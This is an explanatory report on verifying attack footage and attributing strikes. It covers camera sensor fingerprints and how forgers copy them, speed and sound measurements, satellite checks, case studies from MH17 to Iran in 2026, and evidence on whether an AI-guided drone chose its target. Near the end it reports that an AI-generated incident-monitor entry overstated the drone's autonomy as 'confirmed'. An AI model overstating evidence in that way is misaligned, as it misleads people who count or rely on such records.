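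| Phone group | Ordinary score needed (convention: 60) | True matches found, ordinary score | True matches found, new score |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 17 Pro Max, iOS 26.1 | 1,527 | 11.2% | 93.8% |
| Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra, largest group | 1,117 | 30.0% | 44.0% |
| Google Pixel 10 Pro | 2,652 | 50.8% | 60.0% |
| Google Pixel 10 Pro XL | 2,051 | 52.5% | 77.5% |

The iPhone result is good evidence that the shared pattern hides the individual one without destroying it. But the new score still missed more than half of the true matches in the Samsung group, and a 5% false match rate is far too high for a court. The method also assumes that the true phone is among the candidates, and no group had more than six phones. Loison and colleagues do not consider the method ready for casework.

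Video is harder still because a phone shrinks and compresses each frame and often stabilises it digitally, shifting and warping the image to hide hand movement. The test compares each sensor cell with itself, and after warping, the examiner no longer knows which pixel came from which cell. *Source Camera Verification for Strongly Stabilized Videos* (Altinisik and Sencar, 2019) describes earlier work that correctly attributed 86% of videos from phones with milder stabilisation. That work also reached 87.3% accuracy on copies downloaded from YouTube, so recompression alone does not always defeat the test. A person filming while running from an explosion will probably produce a video in which the software has warped different parts of a frame differently. Altinisik and Sencar could verify the source camera for only 23–30% of such videos, though without any false matches.

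Messaging apps degrade the pattern further. WhatsApp's default setting cuts a 12-megapixel photograph to 2 megapixels and compresses it, according to *Apple's Synthetic Defocus Noise Pattern* (2025). In that study, the artificial noise that Apple's portrait mode adds to pictures was still detectable after WhatsApp processed them. Because many iPhones add this noise, it could help identify the kind of phone but not the individual one.

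Examiners can seldom use the noise test on a forwarded clip. Even with a good copy, they need either the suspected camera or a set of pictures known to come from it, and an investigator with an anonymous post has neither. The test is more practical when a witness can supply the original and twenty or thirty other photographs. Examiners can also compare two files to see whether the same camera took both, which might link an anonymous clip to an account's other posts if the platform has left enough of the noise pattern intact.

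### Can a generated image carry a real camera's pattern?

A forger can copy the pattern by collecting the target's public photographs, estimating K̂ from them as an examiner would, and adding it to another picture in proportion to that picture's brightness: I′ = I + αIK̂, where α sets the strength. Goljan and colleagues published this attack in 2011 along with a defence, the triangle test. The test works because the forger's estimate contains traces of the random noise in the stolen photographs, so a forged picture resembles those photographs more closely than a genuine picture from that camera would.

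*Evaluating the Robustness of PRNU Source-Camera Attribution to the Fingerprint-Copy Attack* (Geradts, 2026) reports 100 simulations of the attack and of the triangle test, which is designed to detect it. Each forgery reached the matching score of 60 with changes too small to see. The triangle test caught every forgery at a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of innocent pictures. A textbook statistical cut-off would have wrongly flagged 13%, so examiners have to calibrate the test on pictures they know to be unrelated.

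These results come from small simulated sensors, and Geradts warns against applying the thresholds to real cases. The examiner also needs the photographs that the forger copied from, or a collection that includes them. Neural networks create a further difficulty because they can learn to imitate a camera's traces without copying a particular estimate. In *SpoC*, Cozzolino, Thies and colleagues (2021) used one to add a camera model's traces to generated images, which then fooled detectors of generated images and programs that identify camera models. Geradts cites 2025 work that adds the patterns of individual cameras to AI-generated pictures, and considers detecting such transfers an open problem.

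Generated images can also match a camera by accident. *Boon or Bane* (Klier and Baier, 2026) compared 150 images from ChatGPT 5 and Adobe's Firefly Image 4 with the sensor patterns of 22 phones. At the usual threshold, every ChatGPT image matched every phone, and the false match rate for Firefly was 61%. An anomaly in the pixels at one corner of the generated images caused the false matches, which disappeared when the researchers kept only the centre of each image. The phones were old and the sample was small, but an examiner has little to lose by cropping an image and testing it again.

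The noise pattern can reveal an altered area in a real picture if the examiner tests the picture piece by piece. When an AI editing program replaces part of a photograph, it usually reprocesses the whole image and destroys the pattern everywhere. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) reports that pasting the original pixels back around the edit restores the pattern exactly in the background. If a forger adds a missile this way, the picture as a whole may still match the camera, but the pattern is missing where the missile is. A small missile may cover too few pixels for the examiner to measure that gap.

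An authentic sensor pattern does not prove that the scene was real, because a phone filming a generated airstrike on a monitor still leaves its own pattern on the recording.

### Speed, light and sound

Investigators can measure a munition's speed from its movement between video frames. If it travels 8 metres per frame at 30 frames a second, its speed is 8 × 30 = 240 metres a second, or about 860 kilometres an hour. A jet-powered cruise missile can fly that fast, but a small propeller drone cannot. The measurement narrows down the type of weapon, which can help with attribution only if the parties have different weapons.

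Distance is the main source of error in estimating a missile's speed from video. A camera records angles, so a missile one kilometre away that moves 8 metres between frames looks the same as one two kilometres away that moves 16 metres, at twice the speed. Investigators need a second camera or some other way to locate the flight path, such as the missile passing behind one building and in front of another. Measuring over many frames reduces the error from misjudging the missile's position in the image. If each pixel covers 20 centimetres at one kilometre, a two-pixel mistake changes the nearer missile's measured speed by 5% over one frame but only 0.5% over ten.

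Investigators should also check the frame rate, because a platform may drop or repeat frames and someone may have slowed the video for effect. Falling debris gives a rough check on playback speed, since an object that drops from rest falls 4.9 metres in the first second if air resistance is small. If it takes two seconds to fall that far, the video is running at half speed. Digital stabilisation moves the whole picture, so investigators should measure the missile's position against fixed buildings rather than the edge of the frame.

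Most phone sensors also read the picture one row at a time, which is called a rolling shutter. If reading all 1,080 rows takes 20 milliseconds, the bottom row is recorded 20 milliseconds after the top one, and a missile flying at 240 metres a second covers nearly 5 metres in that time. The distortion is greater when the missile fills more of the frame. A missile diving straight down looks only about 2% too long if the frame covers 216 metres from top to bottom, but about 32% too long if it covers 20 metres, and could then pass for a different model. A very brief flash may light only some of the rows, which can help investigators time it more precisely than the frame rate allows.

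The delay between an explosion's flash and its bang gives its distance from the camera. Light arrives almost at once, while sound travels about 343 metres a second in air at 20°C, so a delay of 5.8 seconds puts the explosion about 2 kilometres away. At 0°C the same delay would mean 1,920 metres, and at 35°C about 2,045 metres. A steady wind of 10 metres a second along the sound's path would change the result by another 58 metres. On a map, the explosion lies where the camera's line of sight to it crosses a circle around the camera whose radius is the calculated distance.

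When several explosions happen close together, an investigator may pair a flash with the wrong bang. If a clip of a distant explosion has no delay between flash and sound, that is suspicious, but an editor may have replaced the soundtrack of real footage. A correct delay is weak evidence that the clip is genuine, because a forger who knows the distance can shift the sound to match.

Investigators can usually still measure a missile's position and the time of a loud bang in a forwarded clip, although compression blurs fine detail. These measurements become unreliable if someone has cut the clip between the flash and the bang, changed its speed or added music.

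### Satellite sensors

An investigator who knows where and roughly when a clip was filmed can check it against satellite images without further information from the file. The first limit on what those images can show is their resolution, the size of the ground area each pixel covers. *Towards a Satellite Image Manipulation and Deepfake Localization Benchmark Dataset* (Arndt, Varshney and colleagues, 2026) uses commercial images at 0.31 to 1 metre per pixel. A house 12 metres wide spans about 39 pixels at 0.31 metres per pixel and four at 3 metres per pixel. An investigator could see in either image that the house had collapsed, but could not find a half-metre hole in its roof in the coarser one.

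Sharp images are useful only if a satellite passed at the right time. *Near-Real-Time Conflict-Related Fire Detection in Sudan Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (Atwal, Pfoser and Rothbart, 2025) uses images from the company Planet, which photographs most places almost daily at 3 metres per pixel. The public satellites Landsat and Sentinel-2 return every 5 to 10 days and often miss short fires. For an airstrike on the Gandahar Market in Omdurman on 25 May 2024, the researchers had one image from 13 May and another from the day of the strike that showed smoke over the market. Without the smoke, the two images would have shown only that the damage occurred sometime in those 12 days.

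Satellites also measure light in separate bands, including some that people cannot see. The Planet images had red, green, blue and near-infrared bands. Healthy plants reflect near-infrared light strongly and charred ground does not, so a burnt field stands out in that band even if it looks merely brown in visible light. The extra band makes forgery harder. Arndt and colleagues used only the three visible bands for their fakes because ready-made image generators require three. A forger can still add a fourth band, but would have to invent one consistent with the other three. Investigators who doubt an image should ask the provider for a file with all the bands.

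The satellite's orbit provides another check. Orbits are public and predictable, so anyone can calculate whether a particular satellite could have photographed a place at the stated time. Most optical satellites pass over at about the same local time each day, usually in the morning, so long evening shadows in an image from one of them would be a reason to suspect the picture or its caption. An orbit check can rule out a claim but cannot confirm it, because a forger can look up when a real satellite passed overhead.

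Radar satellites send out their own pulses and record the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud. They can show that a building has changed shape, but Atwal and colleagues note that radar does not record the spectral signatures that optical sensors do. Radar is therefore better evidence of a collapse than of a fire.

An image from a second provider is the strongest check on a satellite picture, because someone who alters one company's image has no control over what another company's satellite recorded. *OSINT Field Notes #13* (Strick, 2026) describes a military site near St Petersburg that Yandex Maps had covered with copied patches of forest. Google Earth and an archive from the mapping company Esri showed the buildings and paving underneath. In Seoul, where Naver Maps had put trees over a military area, Google Earth showed only a blur, but Esri's archive showed buildings and roads.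 The repeated patches made these edits easy to notice, but comparing providers would have exposed them even if the trees had been convincing.

The comparison works only if the two images are independent. Different map services sometimes buy the same picture from a satellite company, in which case an alteration made before the sale would appear in both. Investigators should therefore check which satellite took each image and when.

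## How often have open-source findings about attacks been confirmed or overturned?

Geolocation and sightlines rest on sound geometry, but investigators can still apply them to the wrong clip or read too much into the result. The best test of a finding is better evidence that emerges later, such as intercepted calls, a second camera or the attacker's own records. There are few such cases and most are famous, so they are a better guide to the kinds of mistakes investigators make than to how often.

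### Two findings that held up

On 17 July 2014 a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. Within days, people had posted photographs and videos of a Buk, a Soviet-designed anti-aircraft launcher, moving through territory held by Russian-backed separatists. One clip, apparently from the next morning, showed it on a lorry with a missile missing. Bellingcat geolocated the images and used them to reconstruct the launcher's route. In November 2014 it reported that the same vehicle had appeared in a Russian military convoy in June, which it linked to Russia's 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade. It identified the vehicle by its dents, damage to a side skirt and the remains of a painted number.

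Official confirmation took years. An international team of police and prosecutors named the same brigade in May 2018. On 17 November 2022 a Dutch court found that a Buk missile fired from a field near Pervomaiskyi had destroyed the aircraft. It convicted three men in their absence for their part in deploying the launcher and acquitted a fourth, but did not establish who had fired the missile. The court considered many of the same pictures, so its judgment is not wholly independent confirmation, but it also had intercepted phone calls, phone-mast data and missile fragments, which fitted the route.

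Another part of Bellingcat's work on MH17 was more disputed. In 2015 it examined satellite pictures that the Russian defence ministry had published to blame Ukraine. It compared the vegetation with dated images in Google Earth and concluded that the pictures were weeks older than the ministry claimed. It also argued that differences in compression within the files showed editing. Specialists in image forensics objected that this technique could not support so firm a conclusion because ordinary processing can leave similar traces, though their objection did not affect the dating argument.

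The Pentagon corrected its account of a drone strike in Kabul in less than three weeks. On 29 August 2021 a US drone struck a car in a courtyard. The Pentagon said it had stopped an imminent attack by the Afghan branch of Islamic State, and its most senior general called the strike "righteous". On 10 September the *New York Times* identified the driver as Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation. Drone operators had watched him load what they took to be explosives, but security cameras at his office had recorded him filling containers with water. The Pentagon had also cited a large secondary explosion, but the damage in the courtyard showed no sign of one. A week later the Pentagon admitted that the strike had killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

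Christoph Koettl of the paper's visual investigations team worked on that story. His colleague Azmat Khan led a wider Pulitzer Prize-winning series on civilian deaths in American airstrikes. According to GIJN, the Pentagon's press secretary said of the coverage, "I cannot say that this process was pleasant."

Reporters got the decisive footage in Kabul from the aid organisation, so it was not open-source evidence in the strict sense. Posted videos and satellite images could have located the courtyard and shown the damage, but not what was in the containers. In April 2022, Russia claimed that Ukraine had staged the bodies in the streets of Bucha, near Kyiv, after Russian troops left. The *Times* refuted this within days by finding the bodies in satellite images from March, when Russia still held the town. But open sources were again not enough to identify the unit responsible, and the *Times*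 needed phone records from the Ukrainian authorities. Malachy Browne told the Reuters Institute that this was perhaps the first time his team had gathered potential evidence for a war crimes tribunal within months of an event.

### The Al-Ahli hospital explosion

After the explosion at Al-Ahli hospital on 17 October 2023, Gaza's health ministry blamed an Israeli strike, and outlets including the *Times* and CNN repeated the claim. Local health officials put the dead at 471, according to The Daily Beast. Israel blamed a failed rocket fired by Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Israel's official X account posted a video as proof, then removed it after a *Times* journalist noticed that its timestamp was well after the blast, as Michigan Public (2023) reported. Another widely viewed clip, presented as footage of the explosion, dated from 2022.

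The more serious mistake involved a genuine, correctly dated recording. A live Al Jazeera camera had filmed a projectile veering, flashing and breaking apart over Gaza City seconds before an explosion on the ground. Israeli and American officials cited the clip as evidence of a failed Palestinian rocket. The Associated Press (AP) relied heavily on it in an analysis of 21 October, after half a dozen experts said fragments of the rocket had most likely hit the hospital.

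People had only one camera to go by, so they took the flash and the fire for two stages of one event. Hours after AP published, an analyst on X drew attention to a livestream from Bat Yam, an Israeli beach town 62 kilometres from the hospital, which gave a second line of sight. *New AP analysis of last month's deadly Gaza hospital explosion* (Biesecker) explains that the projectile came from near Alumim, an Israeli kibbutz about 4 kilometres east of the Gaza border, and that its remains fell in Israel. *A Close Look at Some Key Evidence in the Gaza Hospital Blast* (Toler, Willis and colleagues, 2023), published in the *Times*, had already concluded that the projectile was most likely not the cause of the hospital explosion, and estimated that it burst about two miles from the hospital.

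The table lists the main findings in order. The two government assessments come from JURIST's *Suspicions Shroud Al-Ahli Hospital Blast Probes* (2023), and the assessment by Al Jazeera's own investigators comes from the channel's *What hit al-Ahli Hospital in Gaza?* (2023).

| Date in 2023 | Who | Conclusion | Main material |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 October | US National Security Council | Israel was not responsible | Overhead images, intercepts, open sources |
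| 19 October | Al Jazeera's Sanad agency | Israel had misread the evidence | Time-coded footage, corrected for a 35-second broadcast delay |
| 20 October | French military intelligence | A failed rocket was likely | The small hole in the ground |
| October | Forensic Architecture and partners | The munition came from the direction of Israel | Crater marks and sound |
| 21 October | AP | A rocket from Gaza was likely | Mainly the Al Jazeera clip |
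| 24 October | *New York Times* | The projectile in the clip was most likely not the cause | The clip compared with other videos |
| November | AP, revised | A rocket from Gaza was still likely | Other videos, damage, sound |
| November | Human Rights Watch | Apparently a rocket of a kind Palestinian groups use | Videos, photographs, satellite images, interviews |

AP corrected its reading of the clip but kept its conclusion. It cited three videos of rockets fired from Gaza towards the hospital seconds before the blast, one showing at least 17 rockets. Photographs showed no large crater, and the surrounding buildings were still standing. N.R. Jenzen-Jones, a weapons specialist, thought unburnt rocket fuel best explained the orange fireball. These are strong reasons to rule out a large aircraft bomb but weaker evidence for a failed rocket, because no published video shows one falling on the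 car park. AP should probably have lowered its confidence after losing the evidence it had relied on most.

Nobody has publicly produced fragments of the weapon. US intelligence officials argued that Palestinian militants would have displayed any Israeli debris, while a Hamas spokesman said the weapon had "vaporized". But a Palestinian rocket should also have left debris, and Hamas would have had a reason to hide it. The absence of fragments therefore slightly favours the rocket explanation, but responsibility remains disputed.

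CNN added an editor's note to its forensic analysis, and the *Times* admitted in another that its early coverage had relied too heavily on Hamas's claims. A critic interviewed in Al Jazeera's *Hijacking truth* blamed groupthink, arguing that respected analysts had endorsed one another's theory and that one had shared a video in which the *Wall Street Journal* confidently blamed the same projectile. His criticism of the experts seems fair, because half a dozen people who interpret the same clip in the same way provide little more evidence than one. The governments may not have been independent of one another either, since Israel's military said it had shared its evidence with partner countries' agencies.

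A mistake about one picture would have mattered less in the MH17 case, because different people had filmed the missile launcher in different towns and each location had to fit a plausible route.

### Is there an error rate?

Nobody appears to have published a systematic measure of how often open-source findings about attacks are wrong. Such a study would take a random sample of findings and send investigators to the sites. Khan and Anand Gopal checked the American military's claims this way in 2017, when they visited nearly 150 airstrike sites in northern Iraq. They found that one in five coalition strikes had killed a civilian, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged.

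The closest check comes from Yemen, where the United States carried out more than 1,000 strikes in seven weeks in 2025. Airwars found that at least 224 civilians had died in at least 30 incidents. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) describes an August 2026 report in which the Pentagon accepted three of these incidents, all of which Airwars had referred to it. In Sanaa the Pentagon counted five dead, while Airwars had counted three or four. At the port of Ras Isa the Pentagon counted 80 and Airwars at least 84. In the third incident, at a detention centre, the Pentagon accepted 68 deaths.

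The close agreement on deaths is encouraging, although the Pentagon may have used some of the same information. The findings about the other 27 or more incidents could still be correct, because the military may have investigated them poorly or not at all. So although a military admission can confirm a finding, the lack of one is weak evidence against it. For example, an internal review reportedly found that an American missile had hit the Minab school, yet neither the White House nor the Pentagon had publicly admitted this by late September 2026, according to Responsible Statecraft's *The US kill count in Iran makes the phrase ‘precision strikes’ absurd* (2026).

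Footage that an attacker publishes can provide another check. In Gaza, Airwars and Sky News geolocated more than 70 strikes from videos released by the Israeli military. An Airwars investigator told Nieman Lab that 17 of them matched the exact locations of incidents in which Airwars had already documented civilian harm, with more than 400 reported deaths in total. The matches confirm that strikes hit those places, but not that the other strikes harmed nobody or that the released videos were typical of the military's strikes.

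Monitors' totals are hard to compare because coverage differs so much between wars. An undated listing in Airwars' *Civilian Casualty Archive* has 1,791 incidents for the Palestinian territories, 205 for Ukraine and none for Sudan. The Ukrainian number mostly reflects what Airwars chose to study. Its project on the battle for Kharkiv alone, covering February to May 2022, estimated that explosive weapons killed 275 to 438 civilians.

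Sudan's absence from the list is not evidence of the scale of killing there. When the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group, captured El Fasher in October 2025, Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab reported within days that satellite images showed objects consistent with human bodies and patches of reddish ground. Survivors and UN investigators later described mass killings, confirming the early warning from the images, though the images could not show how many people had died.

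### Counting the dead and naming the attacker in Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 produced more incidents than monitors could examine closely. *Civilian Harm in Iran after One Month of War* (2026), a joint report by Airwars and two other organisations, counted at least 130 incidents of civilian harm by 23 March. In June, Airwars released findings on 1,000 incidents across 14 countries, including countries that Iran attacked. Its Iran page later listed 210 incidents, though that page covers several conflicts. Human Rights Activists in Iran (HRA) counted 6,324 incidents by 8 April in HRANA's *Between Missiles and Repression*. HRA drew on contacts inside the country as well as public sources, and recorded attacks whether or not they harmed civilians.

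The death estimates differ more than the locations do. BBC's *Thousands killed in US-Israeli war on Iran* reports the first two estimates in the table below, and the second comes from HRANA, HRA's news agency. The third is from Hengaw's *At least 7,650 killed in 40 days of war, including 1,030 civilians* (2026).

| Source | Total killed | Civilians | Civilian share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian government, April | 3,468 | 1,460 | 42% |
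| HRANA, May | 3,636 | 1,701 | 47% |
| Hengaw, April | 7,650 | 1,030 | 13.5% |

HRANA could not establish the status of another 714 people and described its figures as absolute minimums. Undercounting could explain why Hengaw found twice as many dead, but it cannot easily explain why Hengaw also found far fewer civilians. The organisations must have identified different deaths or classified people differently. Videos of strikes will rarely settle whether a person killed was a soldier.

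It is also hard to tell American strikes from Israeli ones. Both air forces drop American-made guided bombs, so a fragment that would identify the attacker in another war may have come from either. The joint report attributed the civilian deaths it recorded to American and Israeli forces together. In July 2026, shortly after the US military said it had finished a round of strikes on 90 targets, Iranian media reported further explosions in several provinces. PBS reported that neither the US nor Israel had claimed responsibility for them.

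Investigators can more easily tell whether the United States or Israel launched an attack when only one of them uses the weapon. A missile hit a sports hall in Lamerd during a girls' volleyball match, killing 20 people, according to Iranian authorities. The United States denied responsibility, but experts told the BBC that the weapon was probably a Precision Strike Missile, which the US Army uses and Israel is not known to have. The denial is therefore less credible than it would be if the weapon were an ordinary guided bomb.

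In other cases the attacker identifies itself. New Lines' *US-Israeli Attacks on Iran Show a Pattern of ‘Double-Tap’ Strikes* verified at least seven munitions hitting an unfinished bridge in Karaj on 2 April. A weapons specialist thought they were 2,000-pound guided bombs, which either the US or the Israeli air force could have dropped. Responsibility was clear because President Trump boasted about the strike.

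The same investigation used street videos from several cameras and a satellite image to test Israel's 16 March claim that it had hit an "intelligence command center" in Tehran. The videos placed the explosions at the regional electricity company's compound, and the Airbus satellite image, from 24 March, showed at least ten destroyed buildings there. The layout in Israel's published graphic did not match the compound. This mismatch refuted the graphic, but it could not rule out that Israel believed intelligence officers were using the compound.

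Even an organisation that documents incidents carefully makes small errors. For a strike near a wedding on 1 September 2026, the English text of Airwars' *Iran* puts Kuhestak in Isfahan, an inland province. The Persian text beside it correctly puts it in Hormozgan, on the coast. This looks like a labelling error rather than a failed geolocation, and any reader can catch it because the record is public.

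### Missing images and missing witnesses

Most of the obstacles in Iran had nothing to do with AI. The satellite company Planet first delayed its images of the Middle East by 96 hours, then by 14 days, The American Bazaar (2026) reports. On 4 April, Planet announced that it would indefinitely withhold images from 9 March onward at the US government's request. The company had described the 14-day delay as a way to stop adversaries using the images to attack the United States and its allies, according to Reuters' *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (2026). That concern is reasonable when Iran is firing at American bases, but the restriction also removed evidence about American strikes. HRA had recorded 9 March as the deadliest day up to late March, with at least 252 civilian deaths, though there is no sign that the date was chosen for this reason.

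Other companies could fill only part of the gap. Vantor, formerly Maxar, had long withheld images of American bases, according to Hvylya. Sam Lair, a researcher quoted by Hvylya, said the main problem was how often satellites photographed a place, not how sharp the pictures were. When aircraft bomb a district several times between two images, investigators need videos from the ground to work out which attack caused the damage.

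Investigators did find substitutes. Bellingcat released a map of likely damage in Iran and the Gulf, which it describes in *When Satellite Imagery Goes Dark*. According to The Jerusalem Post, the *Times* used pictures from Iranian propaganda outlets to find damage at nine sites linked to the United States, and checked the pictures against ground videos and blurred satellite images. This was a sensible use of a biased source, although Iran had strong reason to publish its hits and leave out its misses.

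Iran's government also cut most people off from the internet. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Jake Godin of Bellingcat, who was trying to verify reports of a downed American aircraft, could see pictures of debris on pro-Iranian Telegram channels, but that the blackout limited what ordinary people could send abroad. A blackout biases the evidence as well as reducing it, because officials and their supporters can still post. It also cuts monitors off from the families and local contacts who could confirm a death. Families may also face pressure to keep quiet, HRA's deputy director told the BBC.

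Evidence posted online may later disappear. The Israeli military's statement about the Tehran compound, which included an inaccurate graphic, was later missing from some of the military's channels. Platforms also remove material, often under rules against violent content. In 2020 Human Rights Watch checked the social media posts it had cited in its reports since 2007 and found that 11% were gone. Material that nobody had cited or saved may have disappeared at a higher rate.

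Who can do this work increasingly depends on money. Manisha Ganguly of the *Guardian* told the Columbia Journalism Review that she started with a laptop and a phone but now needed expensive software. Emily Tripp, who runs Airwars, said that the *Times* could buy the best satellite images, while non-profit groups competed using much the same visual language. Access to material can also depend on personal trust. Robert Trafford, assistant director of Forensic Architecture, said that most of its material from Gaza now comes from Telegram and other group-based channels, and that some groups admit its researchers because they already know them. A second team without those contacts may be unable to repeat the work.

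## What evidence shows that a machine chose the target?

A video of a drone hitting a building shows very little about who or what chose the building. At 100 kilometres an hour, a ten-second clip covers only about the last 280 metres of the flight. Over that distance, a pilot could be steering the drone by radio, or software could be flying it to fixed coordinates, following an object that a pilot had marked a kilometre earlier, or attacking something it had selected itself. All four would look much the same from the street, because the choice is usually made before the drone comes into view.

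Investigators who have the wreckage can look for parts that one method of control needs and another does not.

| How the drone finds its target | Antenna for a control link | Radio emissions in flight | Computer that processes images | Software that recognises types of object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, by radio | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Not needed |
| Pilot, by fibre-optic cable | No | No | Not needed | Not needed |
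| Fixed coordinates | Not needed | Not needed | Only if it navigates by camera | Not needed |
| Terminal guidance after a pilot marks the object | Yes, unless it uses a cable | Yes, until the link ends | Yes | Sometimes |
| Autonomous, using a camera | Not needed | Not needed | Yes | Yes |

Examiners have to read the software to tell an autonomous drone from one that navigates by camera to fixed coordinates, because the two differ only in the last column of the table. Ukrainian officials say their examiners did this after the attack in Zaporizhzhia.

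### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 about six Russian Molniya drones, cheap fixed-wing aircraft that look like model aeroplanes, flew into the city of Zaporizhzhia in south-eastern Ukraine. One was heading for a petrol station when it failed to get round an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

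The detailed account of the drone's guidance came seven weeks later in the *New York Times*, in Kramer's *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026). His sources were drone experts, Ukrainian commanders and the forensic team that had examined wreckage from this attack and others in the city. They told him that people had programmed the drone to fly to that station and that, once close, it chose its exact target, most likely propane tanks, by itself.

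The reporters saw less than the examiners did. Officials showed them debris from two other drones that had not detonated. The reporters photographed the small computer inside each and sent the pictures to Nvidia, the American chip company, which confirmed that they showed its Jetson Orin module. As Meduza points out, the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Nvidia's reply independently confirms the kind of computer in the photographs, but it is not evidence of what software the computer ran. Readers depend on the Ukrainian side for the claims about the software, the missing antennas and the radio silence.

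It is also unclear which computers the examiners read. Kramer's officials spoke of the chip "in the Zaporizhzhia attack", which involved several drones. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* refers to modules from this attack and from intact test drones. A module from another drone would be good evidence about the type of drone but weaker evidence about the one that hit the wall, because a team testing new software may load different versions on different drones.

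### Antennas, radio silence and computers

According to Kramer, Ukrainian air defence commanders first suspected autonomy because the drones had Nvidia computers and no antennas. A missing antenna is good evidence that nobody was steering by radio. However, a drone flying to fixed coordinates doesn't need a control antenna, and a fibre-optic drone gets its commands through a cable that unwinds behind it. Examiners can easily check for a cable, since it leaves a spool in the wreckage and a long glass thread on the ground. Fixed coordinates are harder to rule out. These drones carried cameras, and a camera that cannot send pictures to a pilot is presumably feeding them to an onboard program, but that program might only be navigating.

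Air defence officials also said that none of the six or so drones gave off radio signals. This largely repeats the evidence that the drones had no transmitter, since a drone without one can't send signals. But it helps rule out the possibility that the explosion tore off an antenna.

Whether a drone seems radio-silent also depends on which frequencies the listener was monitoring. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, relays a Russian military blogger's claim that drones could reach Zaporizhzhia thanks to larger carrier drones that operate with Ukrainian SIM cards. A drone on the mobile phone network does transmit, but its signal is hard to pick out among those of thousands of phones, and its antenna is easy to miss because it can be a strip of metal on a circuit board. The claim comes from one blogger and concerns the carriers, so it is weak evidence about the Molniyas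 of 6 July. Examiners could test it by looking for a modem.

Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told Kramer that nothing showed Russia's trials of autonomous AI better than the Nvidia module. That seems too strong, because Nvidia's Jetson Orin is a general-purpose computer that costs a few hundred dollars, and Russia puts it in weapons that work in different ways. A commentator quoted by UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, said the same module handles terminal guidance in Russia's V2U attack drone. Ukrainian intelligence found a Jetson computer in the signal-processing unit of an upgraded Shahed-type drone, and UNITED24 Media reported only that the computer "is believed" to enable target recognition. The Insider reports that in August 2026 Ukrainian intelligence announced it had also found a Jetson Orin in a new cruise missile.

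A made-up example shows how to weigh such clues. Suppose that 10 of every 100 drones of some type are autonomous, and that all 10 carry the module, as do 45 of the other 90. A drone found with the module would then have a 10 in 55 chance, or about 18%, of being autonomous. Suppose also that all 10 autonomous drones lack an antenna, but only 9 of those 45 do. A drone with the module and no antenna would have a 10 in 19 chance of being autonomous, a little over half. The commanders were therefore right to combine the two clues and treat the result as a reason to look further.

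What a module in the debris shows depends heavily on how common AI drones were at the time, and that has probably changed. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) reported that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI drones at scale in early June 2025, so a module found then was most likely part of a more limited automated system. Ukraine says that Russia began testing autonomous drones over Zaporizhzhia in May 2026, and Meduza notes that Ukrainians had found similar wreckage, with a camera and a computer but no antenna, before the fatal attack.

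### What the software adds

Officials told Kramer that the module was not encrypted, so the examiners could open its files. Some were images of terrain, which the drone could compare with its camera footage to follow landmarks and stay on course even if jamming blocked satellite navigation. A drone that flies to fixed coordinates could use such images in the same way, so they don't show that a machine chose the target. If anything, they are evidence of human choice, since somebody decided which route to load.

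The recognition code is much better evidence. Officials said it showed which types of target the drone had learned to recognise and attack, including propane tanks. A drone that only flies to a given point would not need such a list. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the weapon as "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects".

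Even this code may not have chosen the target. Recognition software can highlight objects on a pilot's screen and let the pilot choose, but that requires a link to the pilot, which these drones apparently lacked. Developers also sometimes run new software in the background, recording what it would have done while a simpler program flies the aircraft.

A planner may also have picked one particular tank and used the software only to correct the aim. For example, a drone might navigate by landmarks to within 30 metres of the chosen tank, after which the software would find the tank and steer into it. This would be terminal guidance to an object that a person had selected. If the station had only one tank, the flight would look the same as that of a drone programmed to find any tank. The difference would appear only if the station had several tanks, or if the drone strayed and came across a tank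 somewhere else.

### Did the machine's choice kill anyone?

The drone hit a wall before it reached a tank, and a drone with no recognition software could have hit the same wall. The published account does not establish whether the software had found a tank and was steering straight at it, with the building in between, or was still following landmarks. If it was still following landmarks, the machine had not yet selected a target when it killed three people, and the immediate cause was poor navigation by a weapon that people had sent to a petrol station in a city.

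Bondar called this the first documented case in which a Russian drone with such a system caused civilian deaths. That description is accurate if the officials are right about the software, because it concerns what the drone carried. People selected the station, and the drone missed it. Yet OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, describes the drone as "independently" selecting and striking the station. The entry also calls the case "confirmed", whereas Ruberry, in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026), presented the claim as something experts believe. Anyone who uses the monitor to count AI incidents would repeat the mistake.

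Flight behaviour alone cannot show that a machine chose the target. Local air defence officials say that the test drones have targeted pumps and propane tanks at petrol stations, and military recruitment centres. Repeated dives at the same kind of object would fit recognition software, but they would also fit a planner who took the positions from a map, because tanks and buildings do not move. An attack on something that arrived after launch would be far more informative. If a drone with no communications link swerved into a lorry that had parked there after launch, nobody could have entered the lorry's position beforehand. Investigators would need footage that showed when the lorry arrived and wreckage that ruled out a link.

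### The Kargu-2 in Libya

When the software is unavailable, claims of autonomy usually rest on statements by makers, soldiers or officials, who often have reasons to exaggerate. In 2025 a Ukrainian general described a Shahed drone with an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer as a "digital predator" that decides and strikes without outside commands, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*. Striking without outside commands doesn't show that a drone chose its target, because a drone with terminal guidance also does this once its link to the operator ends. Russian developers made similar claims at a forum that year, but the Snake Island Institute judged that their systems, like Ukraine's, were still mainly controlled by operators.

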